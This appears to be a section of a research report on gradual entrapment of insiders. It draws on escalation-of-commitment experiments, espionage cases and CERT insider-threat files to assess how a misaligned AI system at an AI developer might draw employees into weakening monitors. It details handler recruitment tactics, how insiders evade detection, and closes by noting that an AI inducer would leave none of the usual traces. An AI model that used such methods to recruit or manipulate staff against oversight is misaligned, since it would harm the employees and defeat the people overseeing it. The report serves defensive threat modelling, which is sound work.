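The two accounts lead to different predictions about who will find it hard to stop. If the cause is self-justification, a successor who had no part in the first decision should not have the problem, whereas if people are trying to recover losses, a successor who thinks of the loss as her own could keep taking risks as readily as the person she replaced.

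Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, separated these explanations using a card game based on poker, with small real payments. In their second experiment, 49 people first said whether they would bet on each of 150 deals, so that the researchers knew their preferences before the game began. During the game, the player made the first bet in a third of the deals. In the rest, a computer made it, either at random or only when the odds favoured the player. In every deal, the player then decided whether to stake another 100 points or keep them.

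The right choice was easy to calculate. A win paid 300 points, so staking the 100 made sense only if the chance of losing was below two-thirds. At the same odds, and after accounting for their earlier preferences, players bet again more often when they had made the first bet themselves than when the computer had made a well-chosen one for them. Responsibility for the first bet therefore seems to encourage people to continue, beyond the effect of liking their own choices. This tendency also helped players when their cards were good, because they often gave up on hands they should have played.

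The third experiment, with 80 people, described outcomes to some as gains and to others as losses. Players bet more when outcomes were described as losses, and responsibility still mattered. Both accounts seem to be partly right, at least in this game. Doerflinger and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study by Negrini and others, which used real payments, found no effect of responsibility. They suggest that its participants knew too little about the odds to judge whether their first investment had been a good one.

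Another difficulty with the self-justification explanation lies in the theory behind it. The theory holds that acting against one's own beliefs causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, which people often relieve by changing the beliefs. In a standard test, participants write an essay defending a view they reject. The theory predicts that those who feel they chose freely to write it will come round to the view more than those who feel they had no choice, because they can't blame anybody else for what they wrote.

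Vaidis and colleagues ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people, according to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply to critics. The sense of free choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes. But people who had written an essay against their own view, freely or not, ended up less hostile to the position they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral.

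Critics reasonably objected that participants in the low-choice group had still felt fairly free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues answer that low-choice participants in nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, yet the researchers who ran those studies still read the results as supporting the theory. They also found that 104 older studies had a median of 13.5 people per condition. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86, and none of the older studies had that many.

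They do not conclude that dissonance theory is false. Their experiment tested one procedure, and others may work. But their result does mean that decades of small positive results are poor evidence for the mechanism that would make an employee defend her own past breaches. The finding about the essays may be more useful, because it suggests that someone who repeatedly has to write the case for an exception could come to believe it a little more each time, whether or not she felt free to refuse. She would then be more like a sincere advocate than a compromised employee.

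### When the bad news keeps coming

Most of these experiments offer one chance to quit, while an employee being entrapped would have several. Jackson and colleagues gave 110 students the role of vice-president at a technology firm with a failing radar project, then asked them up to four times to invest more money or abandon it. The researchers estimated from their model that about 98 per cent continued at the first of these decisions and 68 per cent at the fourth. The students also invested less as they went on.

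The students became angrier and less confident with each decision, and those who lost confidence were more likely to quit at the next one. Still, most of those who reached the fourth decision kept paying for a project that had disappointed them every time.

Jackson and colleagues describe two older studies of repeated decisions that had different results. In one, investment rose after the first failure, fell, and then rose again, while in the other it rose once and then declined over ten rounds. Commitment therefore does not always grow at each step.

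All these participants could walk away without confessing to anything. The students who closed the radar project lost nothing by it, and nobody was going to ask who had approved it. An employee who has broken a rule can also stop without confessing, by declining the next request, but to report what happened she has to admit what she did. Whether she reports depends more on what she is likely to lose than on her psychology.

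### Silence without bias

An employee who helped cause a breach can report her role and suffer a loss *D* now, or stay silent and risk a larger penalty *L* later. If the chance of discovery is *p*, her expected loss from silence is *p* × *L*. If she cares only about her own losses and judges the odds correctly, she stays silent when *p* × *L* is less than *D*.

The numbers below are invented. The chance of discovery is 0.3 throughout, and the units could stand for anything she would hate to lose.

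| Situation | Cost of disclosure | Later penalty | Average cost of silence | Cheaper for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step one | 1 | 4 | 1.2 | Report |
| After step four | 10 | 20 | 6 | Stay silent |
| After step four, with disclosure capped at 2 | 2 | 20 | 6 | Report |

Between step one and step four, the later penalty (*L*) grows fivefold, but her loss from disclosing (*D*) grows tenfold, so silence becomes the better choice for her. Harsher punishment for concealment does not help if the loss from disclosing grows even faster. She is indifferent between disclosure and silence when the chance of discovery equals *D* divided by *L*. That threshold is 25 per cent after step one, 50 per cent after step four, and 10 per cent once the employer caps the loss from disclosing, as a no-fault reporting rule would.

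There is some reason to expect the penalty for disclosure to catch up in this way, because penalties have a ceiling. A person can lose a career only once. After a first small breach, an honest report might lead to an awkward conversation, while concealment might lead to dismissal. After several serious breaches, an honest report might also lead to dismissal, and concealment can add only so much to that. If both penalties kept growing in proportion, the employee would go on reporting however bad things became.

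This arithmetic does not explain how she reaches step four, because by these numbers she would report after step one. She must have missed that early chance, perhaps because she did not know that the first step was a breach, or because she thought the chance of discovery was 10 per cent when it was 30.

A slight taste for gambling on losses could also have been enough to keep an employee silent after step one, because owning up is a certain loss, silence is a gamble, and the margin in favour of reporting is only 0.2. The weak effects that survive replication might therefore matter a good deal at the beginning, when the choice is close, but hardly at all later, when her own interests already favour silence.

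The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the chance of discovery stays fixed as the steps accumulate. Suppose each of the four steps leaves its own trace, and each trace independently has a 0.3 chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one is discovered is then 76 per cent. If discovering one breach exposes the rest, her expected loss is 15.2 from silence and 10 from disclosure, so she reports. She stays silent only if the later steps add little to the risk of being caught, which could happen if the same missing log conceals all of them.

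The model leaves out conscience, which after step four would have to be worth more than 4 units to make her report. It also leaves out the strain of keeping a secret, as well as loyalty, which could lead an employee to speak up to protect her colleagues or to keep quiet because one of them signed the same approval. The model ends when she stays silent, but whoever is directing the entrapment may return with another request, so the consequences of silence include whatever she does next. An employee who foresaw this would have a stronger reason to report early, although people who care less about distant losses than immediate ones will give those consequences less weight.

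Even allowing for these omissions, an honest and sensible employee will not always come forward. Each week she stays silent can leave her with more to lose by telling the truth than by staying silent for another week.

### What helps people to stop

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people out of losing projects. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and judging people on how they made their decisions instead of on how the decisions turned out.

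The third is now in doubt. FORRT's register entry for *Deescalation strategies* lists a two-part replication from 2021 by Schulz-Hardt and others. They kept as close as they could to the original materials and did not get the original effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger version of the accountability treatment. FORRT records the replication as a failure. It lists no other replication of the paper, and so none for the advice about targets or about less threatening outcomes.

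An employer could also give the later decision to a different person. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got a mixed result on this remedy, but it is still a sensible precaution, because Dhanda and colleagues found in their replication that people who inherited a failing choice gave it less money than people who had made it.

Interruptions may also help. In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) periodically stopped some participants during a crossword task and asked whether they wished to continue. These participants became less entrapped than those who could carry on by default. However, a companion experiment that also compared choosing to continue with continuing by default found no such difference.

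For an employee, a minimum target could be a date by which a disabled log must be running again, agreed before anyone disables it. She would then not have to decide, under pressure and already involved, whether the exception had gone on too long. An interruption could be an approval that lapses unless she renews it. Both should make it easier to stop, if the experimental results carry over to her situation. Neither reduces what she could lose by disclosing, so she might let the approval lapse and still say nothing about what happened while the log was off.

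## How have human handlers drawn insiders in, and how often?

Unlike the experiments, spy cases involve insiders who risk prison and handlers who spend months or years working on them. Some handlers do draw insiders in by small steps. The cases give less support to the idea that insiders continue because they are afraid to admit what they have done. More than half of known American spies volunteered without being recruited.

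### What security services teach

CIA officers learn recruitment as a cycle of six steps, according to Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013). They spot somebody with useful access, assess the person's motives and situation, develop a relationship, recruit the person, train and direct the recruit, and finally hand the recruit to a colleague or end the contact. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, worked in much the same order. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) describes a lengthy process in which officers identified a person with access or promise, struck up an acquaintance and watched how the person behaved before proposing anything. Access often mattered more than job title, as it probably would at an AI developer.

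The target sees nothing of the first two steps, and the third can pass for friendship or ordinary business. But people apparently sense something before the third step ends. The Defense Security Service, which oversaw security at American defence contractors, told their staff in *Elicitation and Recruitment* that by the time an offer comes, the officer is fairly confident of the answer and the target probably knows that the relationship is dubious. The pamphlet therefore asks staff to report any suspicious conversation without waiting for an offer. American defence personnel have a duty to do so, according to the Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024).

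Officers traditionally explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego (or excitement). Burkett considers it outdated, because it leads officers to look for weaknesses to exploit and to miss how mixed people's motives are. He prefers RASCLS, which stands for six kinds of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described. A potential target might recognise them like this:

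| Influence | What the target might notice |
|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Small favours or gifts that leave a feeling of debt |
| Authority | Hints of special powers or a prestigious backer |
| Scarcity | A chance that will supposedly vanish without a quick answer |
| Commitment and consistency | Appeals to what the target has already agreed to or handed over |
| Liking | A new friend with strikingly similar interests, who seems to understand the target better than anyone |
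| Social proof | Stories of other people who did the same thing |

The principle of commitment and consistency comes closest to gradual entrapment. Burkett writes that small early commitments can grow into full recruitment, and that the first non-public item a recruit hands over is often something as dull as an internal telephone directory. He adds that this need not involve blackmail, since people like to act consistently with what they have done before.

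Burkett bases his case for RASCLS on decades of social psychology experiments, including the foot-in-the-door studies, so his confidence should probably be discounted in the same way. His most dramatic example is American airmen whom Chinese and North Korean interrogators held during the Korean War. Some began by writing that the United States had racial inequality and later confessed on film that they had dropped germ bombs. Burkett concedes that not every prisoner did this. Unlike employees, the prisoners also couldn't go home and think over what they were being asked to do.

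He is more persuasive about coercion, because there he reports how the CIA trains its own people. Its instructors discourage blackmail because a coerced agent tends to be resentful, does just enough to avoid punishment, and may turn on the officer. A competent handler would therefore often avoid blackmail.

### The Schultz case

Korbein Schultz was a US Army intelligence analyst who trained other soldiers to handle classified material. Prosecutors described his dealings almost day by day in the indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), and he later pleaded guilty to every charge.

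Shortly after Schultz received his Top Secret clearance, someone posing as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work website. When Schultz was sentenced, the U.S. Department of Justice said the conspiracy began in May 2022, though the start date in the indictment is June. The client wanted to know what the war in Ukraine implied for the defence of Taiwan. Schultz sent a draft on 6 July and received $200.

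By then he knew that a client overseas was paying a serving analyst for military opinions. The indictment does not describe the draft as restricted. If he had reported the arrangement at this point, he might have lost the side job and faced some embarrassment.

Two days later Schultz himself proposed a "long-term partnership". On 12 July the client asked for documents that were not publicly available and explained that public material would earn less. No honest consultancy would ask a soldier for that, and Schultz knew the rules well enough to teach them. The next step in the indictment came two weeks later, on 26 July, when he sent a document about the HIMARS rocket launcher. Those two weeks were the best time to report the client, because he had strong grounds for suspicion and, as far as the indictment shows, little to confess.

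The following day the client offered more money for "internal-only" material, and Schultz downloaded another HIMARS document from a government computer and sent it that same day. The two also discussed untraceable communications, and by 29 July, only 23 days after the $200, they were planning to disguise the payments as "car customization". From then on, Schultz could not have reported the client without confessing, and he could no longer claim to have misunderstood what the client wanted.

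The requests became more specific in August. Schultz photographed pages about the F-22 fighter from a screen, and sent material on a rescue helicopter and on intercontinental missiles. All three documents carried banners warning that the law restricted their export. The client told him that documents officially marked "controlled" would usually bring $1,000 each, and classified ones more.

In late September the client suggested a "third partner". Schultz had a friend, also an Army intelligence analyst, at the command responsible for China and its region. He and the client agreed to recruit the friend in a "nice and slow fashion", but Schultz passed on a first file from the friend within ten days. The friend may not have known where it was going. If so, the friend could still have reported the request with almost no personal consequences, whereas Schultz was by now a handler himself.

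In February 2023 Schultz signed a memorandum acknowledging that he must report any unauthorised approach for sensitive information within 24 hours. The rule was clear and useful for someone who had just received a first odd message, but Schultz had already accepted nine of the payments listed in the indictment, worth about $20,400. Obeying it would have meant admitting to months of crime. Proposals to offer spies a safe way back try to address this difficulty.

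That August, he and the client discussed the arrest of two Navy sailors accused of passing information to Chinese intelligence, and the client urged more care. A month later Schultz, then deployed overseas, wrote that they could "start back working!" when he returned. He continued until his arrest in March 2024. He sent at least 92 documents and received about $42,000 in 14 payments, or roughly $460 a document, and a judge sentenced him to 84 months in prison. He had promised to look for classified material, but the documents he sent were restricted but unclassified, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*. He also suspected that his client had ties to the Chinese government.

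The requests escalated from an opinion paper to weapons manuals, much as the hypothesis of gradual entrapment predicts. But Schultz is a poor example of someone who was trapped. He suggested the partnership himself and talked of moving to Hong Kong to work for the client in person. The indictment mentions no threat and no attempt by Schultz to get out. After he had cooperated for a year, the client offered him a "big signing bonus".

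The case also doesn't show that the small steps changed him. He wanted a long-term partnership after one payment of $200, so he might have accepted a blunter offer. The first paper could also have served to find analysts who were already willing to go further. If ten analysts wrote one and nine dropped the client when asked for internal documents, only the tenth would appear in an indictment. Court records leave out such refusals, whereas Freedman and Fraser could count them.

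### Recruiters who were friends and colleagues

A Cold War spy ring in West Germany grew through people who already knew each other. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) traces it to Zoltan Szabo, an American sergeant born in Hungary, whom Hungarian military intelligence recruited in 1971. By 1975 Szabo had recruited Clyde Conrad, who looked after classified war plans for an infantry division. Conrad made more than $1 million from the plans and later recruited younger soldiers.

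Conrad first asked Sergeant Roderick Ramsay to photograph people he was meeting and to carry money from one country to another, and only later to steal classified documents. Ramsay then used the same approach on other soldiers, without telling Conrad. The early tasks were odd but not obviously espionage, so this resembles gradual entrapment more closely than Schultz's case does. However, Conrad looked for soldiers who needed money and had already shown that they would break Army rules, so it is hard to tell how much the early favours helped to draw them in.

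At least four co-workers did not join Conrad when he approached them about an illegal way to make money, but none of them reported him. One later told investigators that he had assumed Conrad "had something going", like almost everyone else in the Army at the time. These men had apparently done nothing wrong, so they had little to lose by reporting the approach. They kept quiet because petty illegality seemed normal. Making disclosure less risky would not have led them to come forward unless their employer had also changed what they thought worth mentioning.

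Two later cases involve Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who collected information for a contact in China. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Kuo cultivated James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer whose new consulting business had no other client. Fondren wrote opinion papers for $800 to $1,500 each. In 2001 he took a government job and regained a Top Secret clearance, but he kept writing, and some of the papers drew on classified information. His task hardly changed when his circumstances did. He neither declared his client nor dropped him when he took the job, though that was an obvious time to do either.

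Kuo's other source, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, hoped for a well-paid consulting job after he left government. Kuo took him to restaurants and Las Vegas, and asked first for publicly available reports and then for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan. A hidden camera recorded him worrying that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a report. His case shows that an insider can know he is breaking the law without knowing whom he is helping.

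Someone who reports the first strange request leaves much less of a public record than Schultz or Conrad did, because there is no crime to prosecute and security services have reasons to keep the approach quiet. Researchers who work from prosecutions therefore learn little about how people avoided being drawn in.

### How many spies did somebody recruit?

The best public count comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Herbig used its database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences and grouped them by when they began. How two of them became involved is unknown.

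| How they became involved | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |
| Recruited by friends or family | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |

In the most recent group, about 60 per cent volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited. A foreign intelligence service recruited about 60 per cent of those recruits, so professional handlers account for roughly one in four known cases. Sixty-seven people in 26 years is fewer than three a year across the whole country.

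These figures end in 2015, before Schultz met his client. The U.S. Army's *Foreign Intelligence Recruiting U.S. Gov't Employees* (2025) warns staff about foreign intelligence services that pose as employers and exploit job insecurity. If such approaches have become common, recruits may now make up a larger share than Herbig found.

Money remains the most common motive. Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, 37 (55 per cent) were motivated at least partly by money, 30 by divided loyalties, 22 by ingratiation, or a wish to please somebody, and 20 by disgruntlement. Herbig's summary puts money at 28 per cent because it counts money as a share of all 134 motives recorded, and many people had several.

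Coercion was rare. It was the only or main motive for five of the 209, all of whom began before 1980, and it played any part for just two of the 67 recent cases. This is weaker evidence against entrapment than it seems, because most of the people in the database had volunteered and did not need to be coerced. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) breaks down motives by type of recruitment for 148 people in an earlier version of the database. Coercion played a part for 7 of the 32 people whom a foreign service recruited and for none of the 94 volunteers. Money was a much more common motive among those recruits, motivating 21 of the 32.

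The coding also has no category for the kind of entrapment most relevant here, in which someone carries on because the consequences of confessing have become too severe. Coercion covers only pressure from somebody else, such as blackmail, so a person who began for money and became trapped in this way would probably be coded under money. Coders worked from press reports and court papers, often with only the spy's later excuses as evidence of motive, and Herbig acknowledges that ranking a person's motives is subjective. The figures are good evidence that handlers seldom rely on threats, but poor evidence of how many spies wanted to stop and felt unable to.

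### Spies who walk in

Most spies volunteered in all three periods, so an employer might reasonably worry less about patient handlers and more about staff who are angry, short of money or committed to another cause. The later figures include people who leaked to the press or the public, who hardly need a recruiter. They account for seven of the transmissions since 1990. If those came from seven separate volunteers, leaving them out would lower the volunteers' share from 59 to 54 per cent, still a majority.

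The usual reply is that researchers can count only the spies who were caught, and volunteers are easier to catch. A volunteer has to find a buyer, often by contacting an embassy that the FBI is watching, whereas a recruit has professional help from the start. Herbig and Wiskoff's figures support this. The authorities intercepted 38 per cent of volunteers before they had passed on anything, compared with 9 per cent of those recruited by friends or family and 3 per cent (one person out of 32) of those recruited by a foreign service.

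The recent cases include 39 volunteers and 27 recruits, but a difference in detection rates would not have to be enormous to reverse that order. If volunteers were 1.44 times as likely as recruits to be caught, the true numbers would be equal. If they were twice as likely, recruits would make up 58 per cent of all spies.

But the interception figures do not establish a ratio like that, because they show only who failed at the outset, and a recruit who survives the first attempt may still get caught years later. Many of those who failed were also young servicemen in the 1980s who tried to make money with little idea how to go about it. Excluding everyone who was intercepted, 58 of the remaining 109 people in the 2002 data (53 per cent) were volunteers, so the bias is real but the part researchers can measure is modest.

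Public cases don't show how much spying remains hidden. At least six Americans were already spying when they were screened again, yet kept their security clearances, so some careful spies have surely never come to light. The number of public cases also depends on policy. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of its threefold rise in the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute.

The line between volunteers and recruits is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, counts as a volunteer because he walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985. As Burkett tells it, he planned a single exchange, some names for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him and assured him that his safety was the KGB's only concern, then pointed out that the KGB could not protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote down almost every source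 the CIA had in the Soviet Union. His first offence was his own idea, but it put him in danger, and Cherkashin used that danger to draw him into a far worse one without threatening him. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing an earlier breach driving a later one, but a count of recruits would leave it out because Ames volunteered.

Volunteering may be rarer at an AI developer than in espionage, because an employee who wanted to help a misaligned AI system would first have to know that it was misaligned and had a use for help, and the system would have strong reason to hide both. A would-be spy already knows that foreign governments buy secrets and where their embassies are. Fewer volunteers would mean fewer insiders overall, but recruits would make up a larger share of those who did help.

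Neither the objection nor the reply shows how often an approach succeeds. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people a handler approached, how many stopped answering after the first paid essay, and how many went to security. PERSEREC's database includes only people who spied or tried to, so it leaves out those who refused. The services that made the approaches could count the refusals but have little reason to publish the number.

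## What do the CERT case files show about insiders who go unnoticed?

PERSEREC's database covers only espionage and related offences. CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has built a comparable collection of case files since 2002 that covers insiders at banks, tax offices and manufacturers. The files show that many insiders went unnoticed for years, often while their employers held records that could have exposed them. The files are much weaker evidence on whether small steps drew those insiders in.

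### How a case gets into the files

CERT and the US Secret Service first studied about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002, and CERT had more than 700 cases by 2012. Its researchers work largely from court documents, Justice Department press releases and news reports. For about 150 cases, they also interviewed people, mostly employers, prosecutors and investigators. King (2012) reports in *Spotlight On* that only three interviewees were convicted insiders. The files are therefore a good guide to what insiders did, but they provide little evidence about whether any of them wanted to stop.

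*Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (Software Engineering Institute, 2019) gives later counts of malicious insiders in the United States. It covers public cases, mostly in federal criminal courts, and leaves out any that a court dismissed or the parties settled.

Many insider offences are never prosecuted. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Insider Threat Study* that prosecution is expensive, sentences are often light and publicity can embarrass the employer. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) cite a survey in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* in which 72 per cent of organisations with insider attacks had handled at least one internally, without taking legal action or involving the police.

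The CERT files count only malicious insiders, so they also leave out two of the three end states that an AI system might bring about. An unwitting helper has no malicious intent, and a sincere advocate who argues openly against a monitor commits no crime. A compromised employee could appear in the files, but she would look like any other offender unless a prosecutor had a reason to record that she was afraid to confess.

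### How many did an outsider recruit?

In the 2019 count, 238 insiders (21.3 per cent) colluded with at least one outsider, and outsiders recruited or induced 157 (14.0 per cent). The percentages imply a total of about 1,100 insiders. If all 157 are among the 238, outsiders recruited or induced about two-thirds of the insiders who colluded with them.

Recruits make up a smaller share of CERT's cases than of espionage cases, where Herbig found that they accounted for about 40 per cent of recent known cases. One likely reason is that a spy needs a customer, while an embezzler can keep the money. CERT's figure may also be too low, because the researchers could not tell whether anyone else was involved with 123 of the people.

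King examined the 24 cases in the collection with ties to organised crime. The typical insider held a low-level, non-technical job, and all the insiders acted for money. In 14 of the cases, outsiders had approached employees and offered to pay them. The average loss was above $3 million, but this is a poor guide to a typical case because a single fraud at a city tax office accounted for $48 million. At an average of $3 million, the 24 cases would total $72 million, which would leave an average of about $1 million for the other 23.

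Engineers at an AI developer have more in common with insiders who stole intellectual property to benefit a foreign organisation. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) reports 29 such cases, and more than 70 per cent of the insiders were scientists or engineers. The foreign organisation clearly made the first contact in only six cases. The insider did so in 11, and it is unclear who did in the other 12.

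### Three cases that grew

Collins and colleagues describe one engineer who accepted an invitation to lecture in the country where he was born. During the trip, a company there offered him consulting work. Over more than five years, it paid him more than $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, worth an estimated $45 million or more. His employer found out only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign company.

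The progression from a lecture to advice to secrets is the kind we would expect in gradual entrapment. The engineer could have mentioned the lecture to anyone, and probably the consulting offer too. But if that offer was a thinly disguised proposal to buy secrets, he took one large step rather than several small ones.

In the second case, which King describes, the task hardly changed but more people joined in. A car salesman befriended a low-level employee of a credit-reporting company who was shopping for a car. After learning what the job involved, the salesman offered $150 for each credit report the employee altered, so that people with poor credit could buy cars. The employee brought in colleagues until five of them were taking part, which left fewer people who might report the scheme. Two of the five had authority to override the check that should have caught the changes, and the scheme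 ran for more than a year before a routine audit exposed it.

The $48 million fraud lasted almost 20 years. A tax office employee issued refund cheques to fake companies, and her niece paid them into the companies' accounts. Because the employee had helped design the office's new computer system, she could persuade managers to exempt her department from the system's auditing process. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to an insider weakening oversight. The exemption presumably looked like an ordinary management decision, and CERT's count of malicious insiders would not include the managers who unwittingly helped her by granting it.

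### Years before anyone notices

Cummings and colleagues studied 80 financial frauds, 67 committed by insiders and 13 by outsiders. They could reconstruct the timeline for 47 of the insiders. On average, these 47 had worked for their employer for more than five years before their first known fraud, and another 32 months passed before anyone detected it.

The five years could mean that most of the insiders were honest for a long time and then changed, in which case vetting at hiring would have found little. But that period ends at the first fraud investigators could identify. Smaller irregularities may have come earlier, and a study of entrapment would need evidence of those steps. The researchers found no common event, such as a divorce or bankruptcy, that set off the frauds.

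The 32-month average is probably too short for fraud in general, because it leaves out frauds that nobody has discovered.

Cummings and colleagues also conclude that "low and slow" criminals did more damage and escaped detection for longer. But they had sorted the cases by duration, so the slow criminals escaped detection for longer by definition. Frauds of 32 months or more cost an average of about $479,000, modestly more than the $383,000 average for shorter ones. Where the number of thefts is known, each long fraud involved at least 18. That shows persistence but not necessarily escalation, since an insider could take the same amount every month.

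Trust seems to have helped some insiders go unnoticed for longer. An accountant performed so well that her employer gave her sole responsibility for two clients' accounts. She added a fictitious employee to one client's payroll and paid herself through it for six years, until her supervisor, who owned that business, noticed missing money while preparing to buy a house. Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for those by other employees. In *Illicit Cyber Activity Involving Fraud*, Trzeciak (2013) says that managers had earned trust through a period of loyal service.

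Audits uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds, while software is known to have helped detect only 6 per cent. Fraud-detection software has had many years to improve since then, so the 6 per cent figure is a poor guide to what monitoring could detect now.

### The 2006 model

Band and colleagues, a joint team from CERT and PERSEREC, made the most detailed attempt to explain why employers miss insiders. They compared 30 cases of computer sabotage with nine of espionage and made six observations. Totals in the table are smaller where the files lacked information.

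| Observation | Saboteurs | Spies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits or problems had raised the risk | 18 of 18 | 9 of 9 |
| Stressful events came before the act | 29 of 30 | 6 of 9 |
| Other people could have seen worrying behaviour | 27 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Technical actions could have alerted the employer | 27 of 28 | 8 of 8 |
| The employer ignored or missed rule violations | 23 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
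| Weak physical or electronic access controls made the act easier | 28 of 30 | 8 of 8 |

These proportions don't show how harmful insiders differ from other employees, because the team had no comparison group of harmless employees. Most people go through something stressful at some point, and plenty of harmless employees argue with colleagues or break rules, so a company that used the table as a checklist would raise many false alarms. The team also checked the model against the same cases it had used to build it. Band and colleagues call the model descriptive and say that building a predictive one would take more research.

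Three of the nine spies showed no sign of stress beforehand, and these cases may matter most for gradual entrapment. Band and colleagues suggest that foreign contacts may have influenced these three more than the other six. If a capable handler can draw in employees who are not under stress, an employer that watches for unhappy staff will miss some of them.

The rest of the model consists of feedback loops, in which the effects of a change eventually strengthen or weaken it. In one of these loops, the *trust trap*, trust and a lack of findings reinforce each other.

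Band and colleagues illustrate this loop with Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for more than 15 years and handed over more than 6,000 pages of classified documents. The FBI's case system logged every search he made, including searches for his own name and for the places where he left material. Nobody reviewed the logs until he was under suspicion. When a password-cracking program turned up on his computer, he said he had needed it to install a colour printer, and he faced no consequences.

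His case fits only part of the loop. It shows that trust and unread logs went together, but not that the FBI had once read the logs and gradually stopped. Clean audits are also hard to interpret, because an honest workforce produces them too. These files also can't replace the discredited laboratory finding that people overlook a gradual decline in someone's honesty. To test that idea, researchers would have to compare insiders whose misconduct grew gradually with others who broke a serious rule right away.

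The loop can also run in reverse, with suspicion leading to more checks and more discoveries. For at least seven months, Leandro Aragoncillo searched the same FBI system for material on the Philippines that his job gave him no reason to see, and he printed or downloaded 101 classified documents. Then he tried to help an accomplice whom immigration officers had arrested. His superiors became suspicious, started checking and caught him copying classified information to a disk.

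An insider who gets away with breaking rules sees less risk in breaking more, a loop the team calls *unobserved emboldening*. One lead developer kept the only copy of his organisation's source code for years and refused to document it. His managers never asked for backups because they thought asking would show distrust. When new managers did ask, he refused. A month after learning that he was to be demoted, he wiped his laptop and resigned, and the organisation needed more than six months to recover usable code.

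Punishment can also backfire. A 20-year-old webmaster at a government facility was often late, quarrelled with colleagues and broke security rules. After managers threatened to dismiss him, he was late seven more times, so they reduced his access. He then broke into his supervisor's computer, found a draft dismissal letter and planted code designed to damage the network. Band and colleagues call this loop *disgruntlement sanctioning escalation*. Punishment adds to the insider's stress, which leads to more violations and more punishment.

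Money from a crime can also leave the offender needing more. Hanssen wanted money to pay his debts, but the payments from Moscow encouraged him to spend well beyond his means.

None of the model's ten loops describes an insider who carries on because the consequences of confessing have become too severe. In the closest one, punishment makes insiders hide their violations more carefully. Emboldening is almost the opposite of entrapment, since the insider continues because he feels safe rather than cornered. The two would be hard to tell apart from outside, though, and the same person could move from one to the other when an investigation begins. The team built its loops from what it saw in the cases, so the lack of an entrapment loop is some evidence that entrapment is not common, but the evidence is weak because insiders themselves were seldom asked.

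### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a psychologist who had worked on the 2006 model, later arranged much the same material as a sequence. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a path with four elements. A person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a drinking problem or a history of breaking rules. The person then comes under personal, professional or financial stress and begins to behave in ways that worry others. The organisation responds badly, either ignoring the signs or acting so harshly that it makes matters worse.

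Few employees show all four elements, and a good response can take even those who do off the path. Shaw and Sellers describe a bad response, in which a company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he launched hacking attacks against the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

Shaw and Sellers also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". If that is right, an AI system could fully entrap only a small minority of employees. It could still use the rest, because a well-adjusted engineer can unknowingly approve a harmful change. But the claim is based on people whom investigators had already caught, and whose lives they had searched for explanations.

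Such searches leave much room for interpretation, as the coding of stress shows. Band and colleagues list Aragoncillo among the three spies whom stress did not affect, whereas Shaw and Sellers say financial stress partly motivated his spying. Shaw co-wrote both accounts. New information may have emerged in the nine years between them, but if the coding of a well-known case can change this much, it is a weak basis for judging a current employee.

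Tests of the path have been limited. PERSEREC reviewed the evidence on predispositions to decide whether the Defense Department should screen more applicants for them, and called the path a descriptive framework whose lack of predictive power limits its use for policy. A pilot study of a scoring tool based on the path found average scores of 14.8 for people with no known problems, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. The order is encouraging, but investigators know far more about an offender's drinking, debts and quarrels than an employer knows about an ordinary employee's, so part of the gap could reflect how closely each person had been investigated. A fairer test would score employees in advance and wait to see who did harm, which would take years and a very large workforce.

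### If the inducer were one of the company's own tools

In nearly all of these cases an outsider induced the employee to act, and outsiders leave traces. They pay money, arrange trips and have former employees who may talk, which is how the engineer's employer learned about him. Band and colleagues note that organisations usually identified a spy after hearing of suspicious activity outside work. An AI system that an employee uses all day would not need to pay or meet anyone, so checks on unexplained wealth or foreign travel would find nothing.

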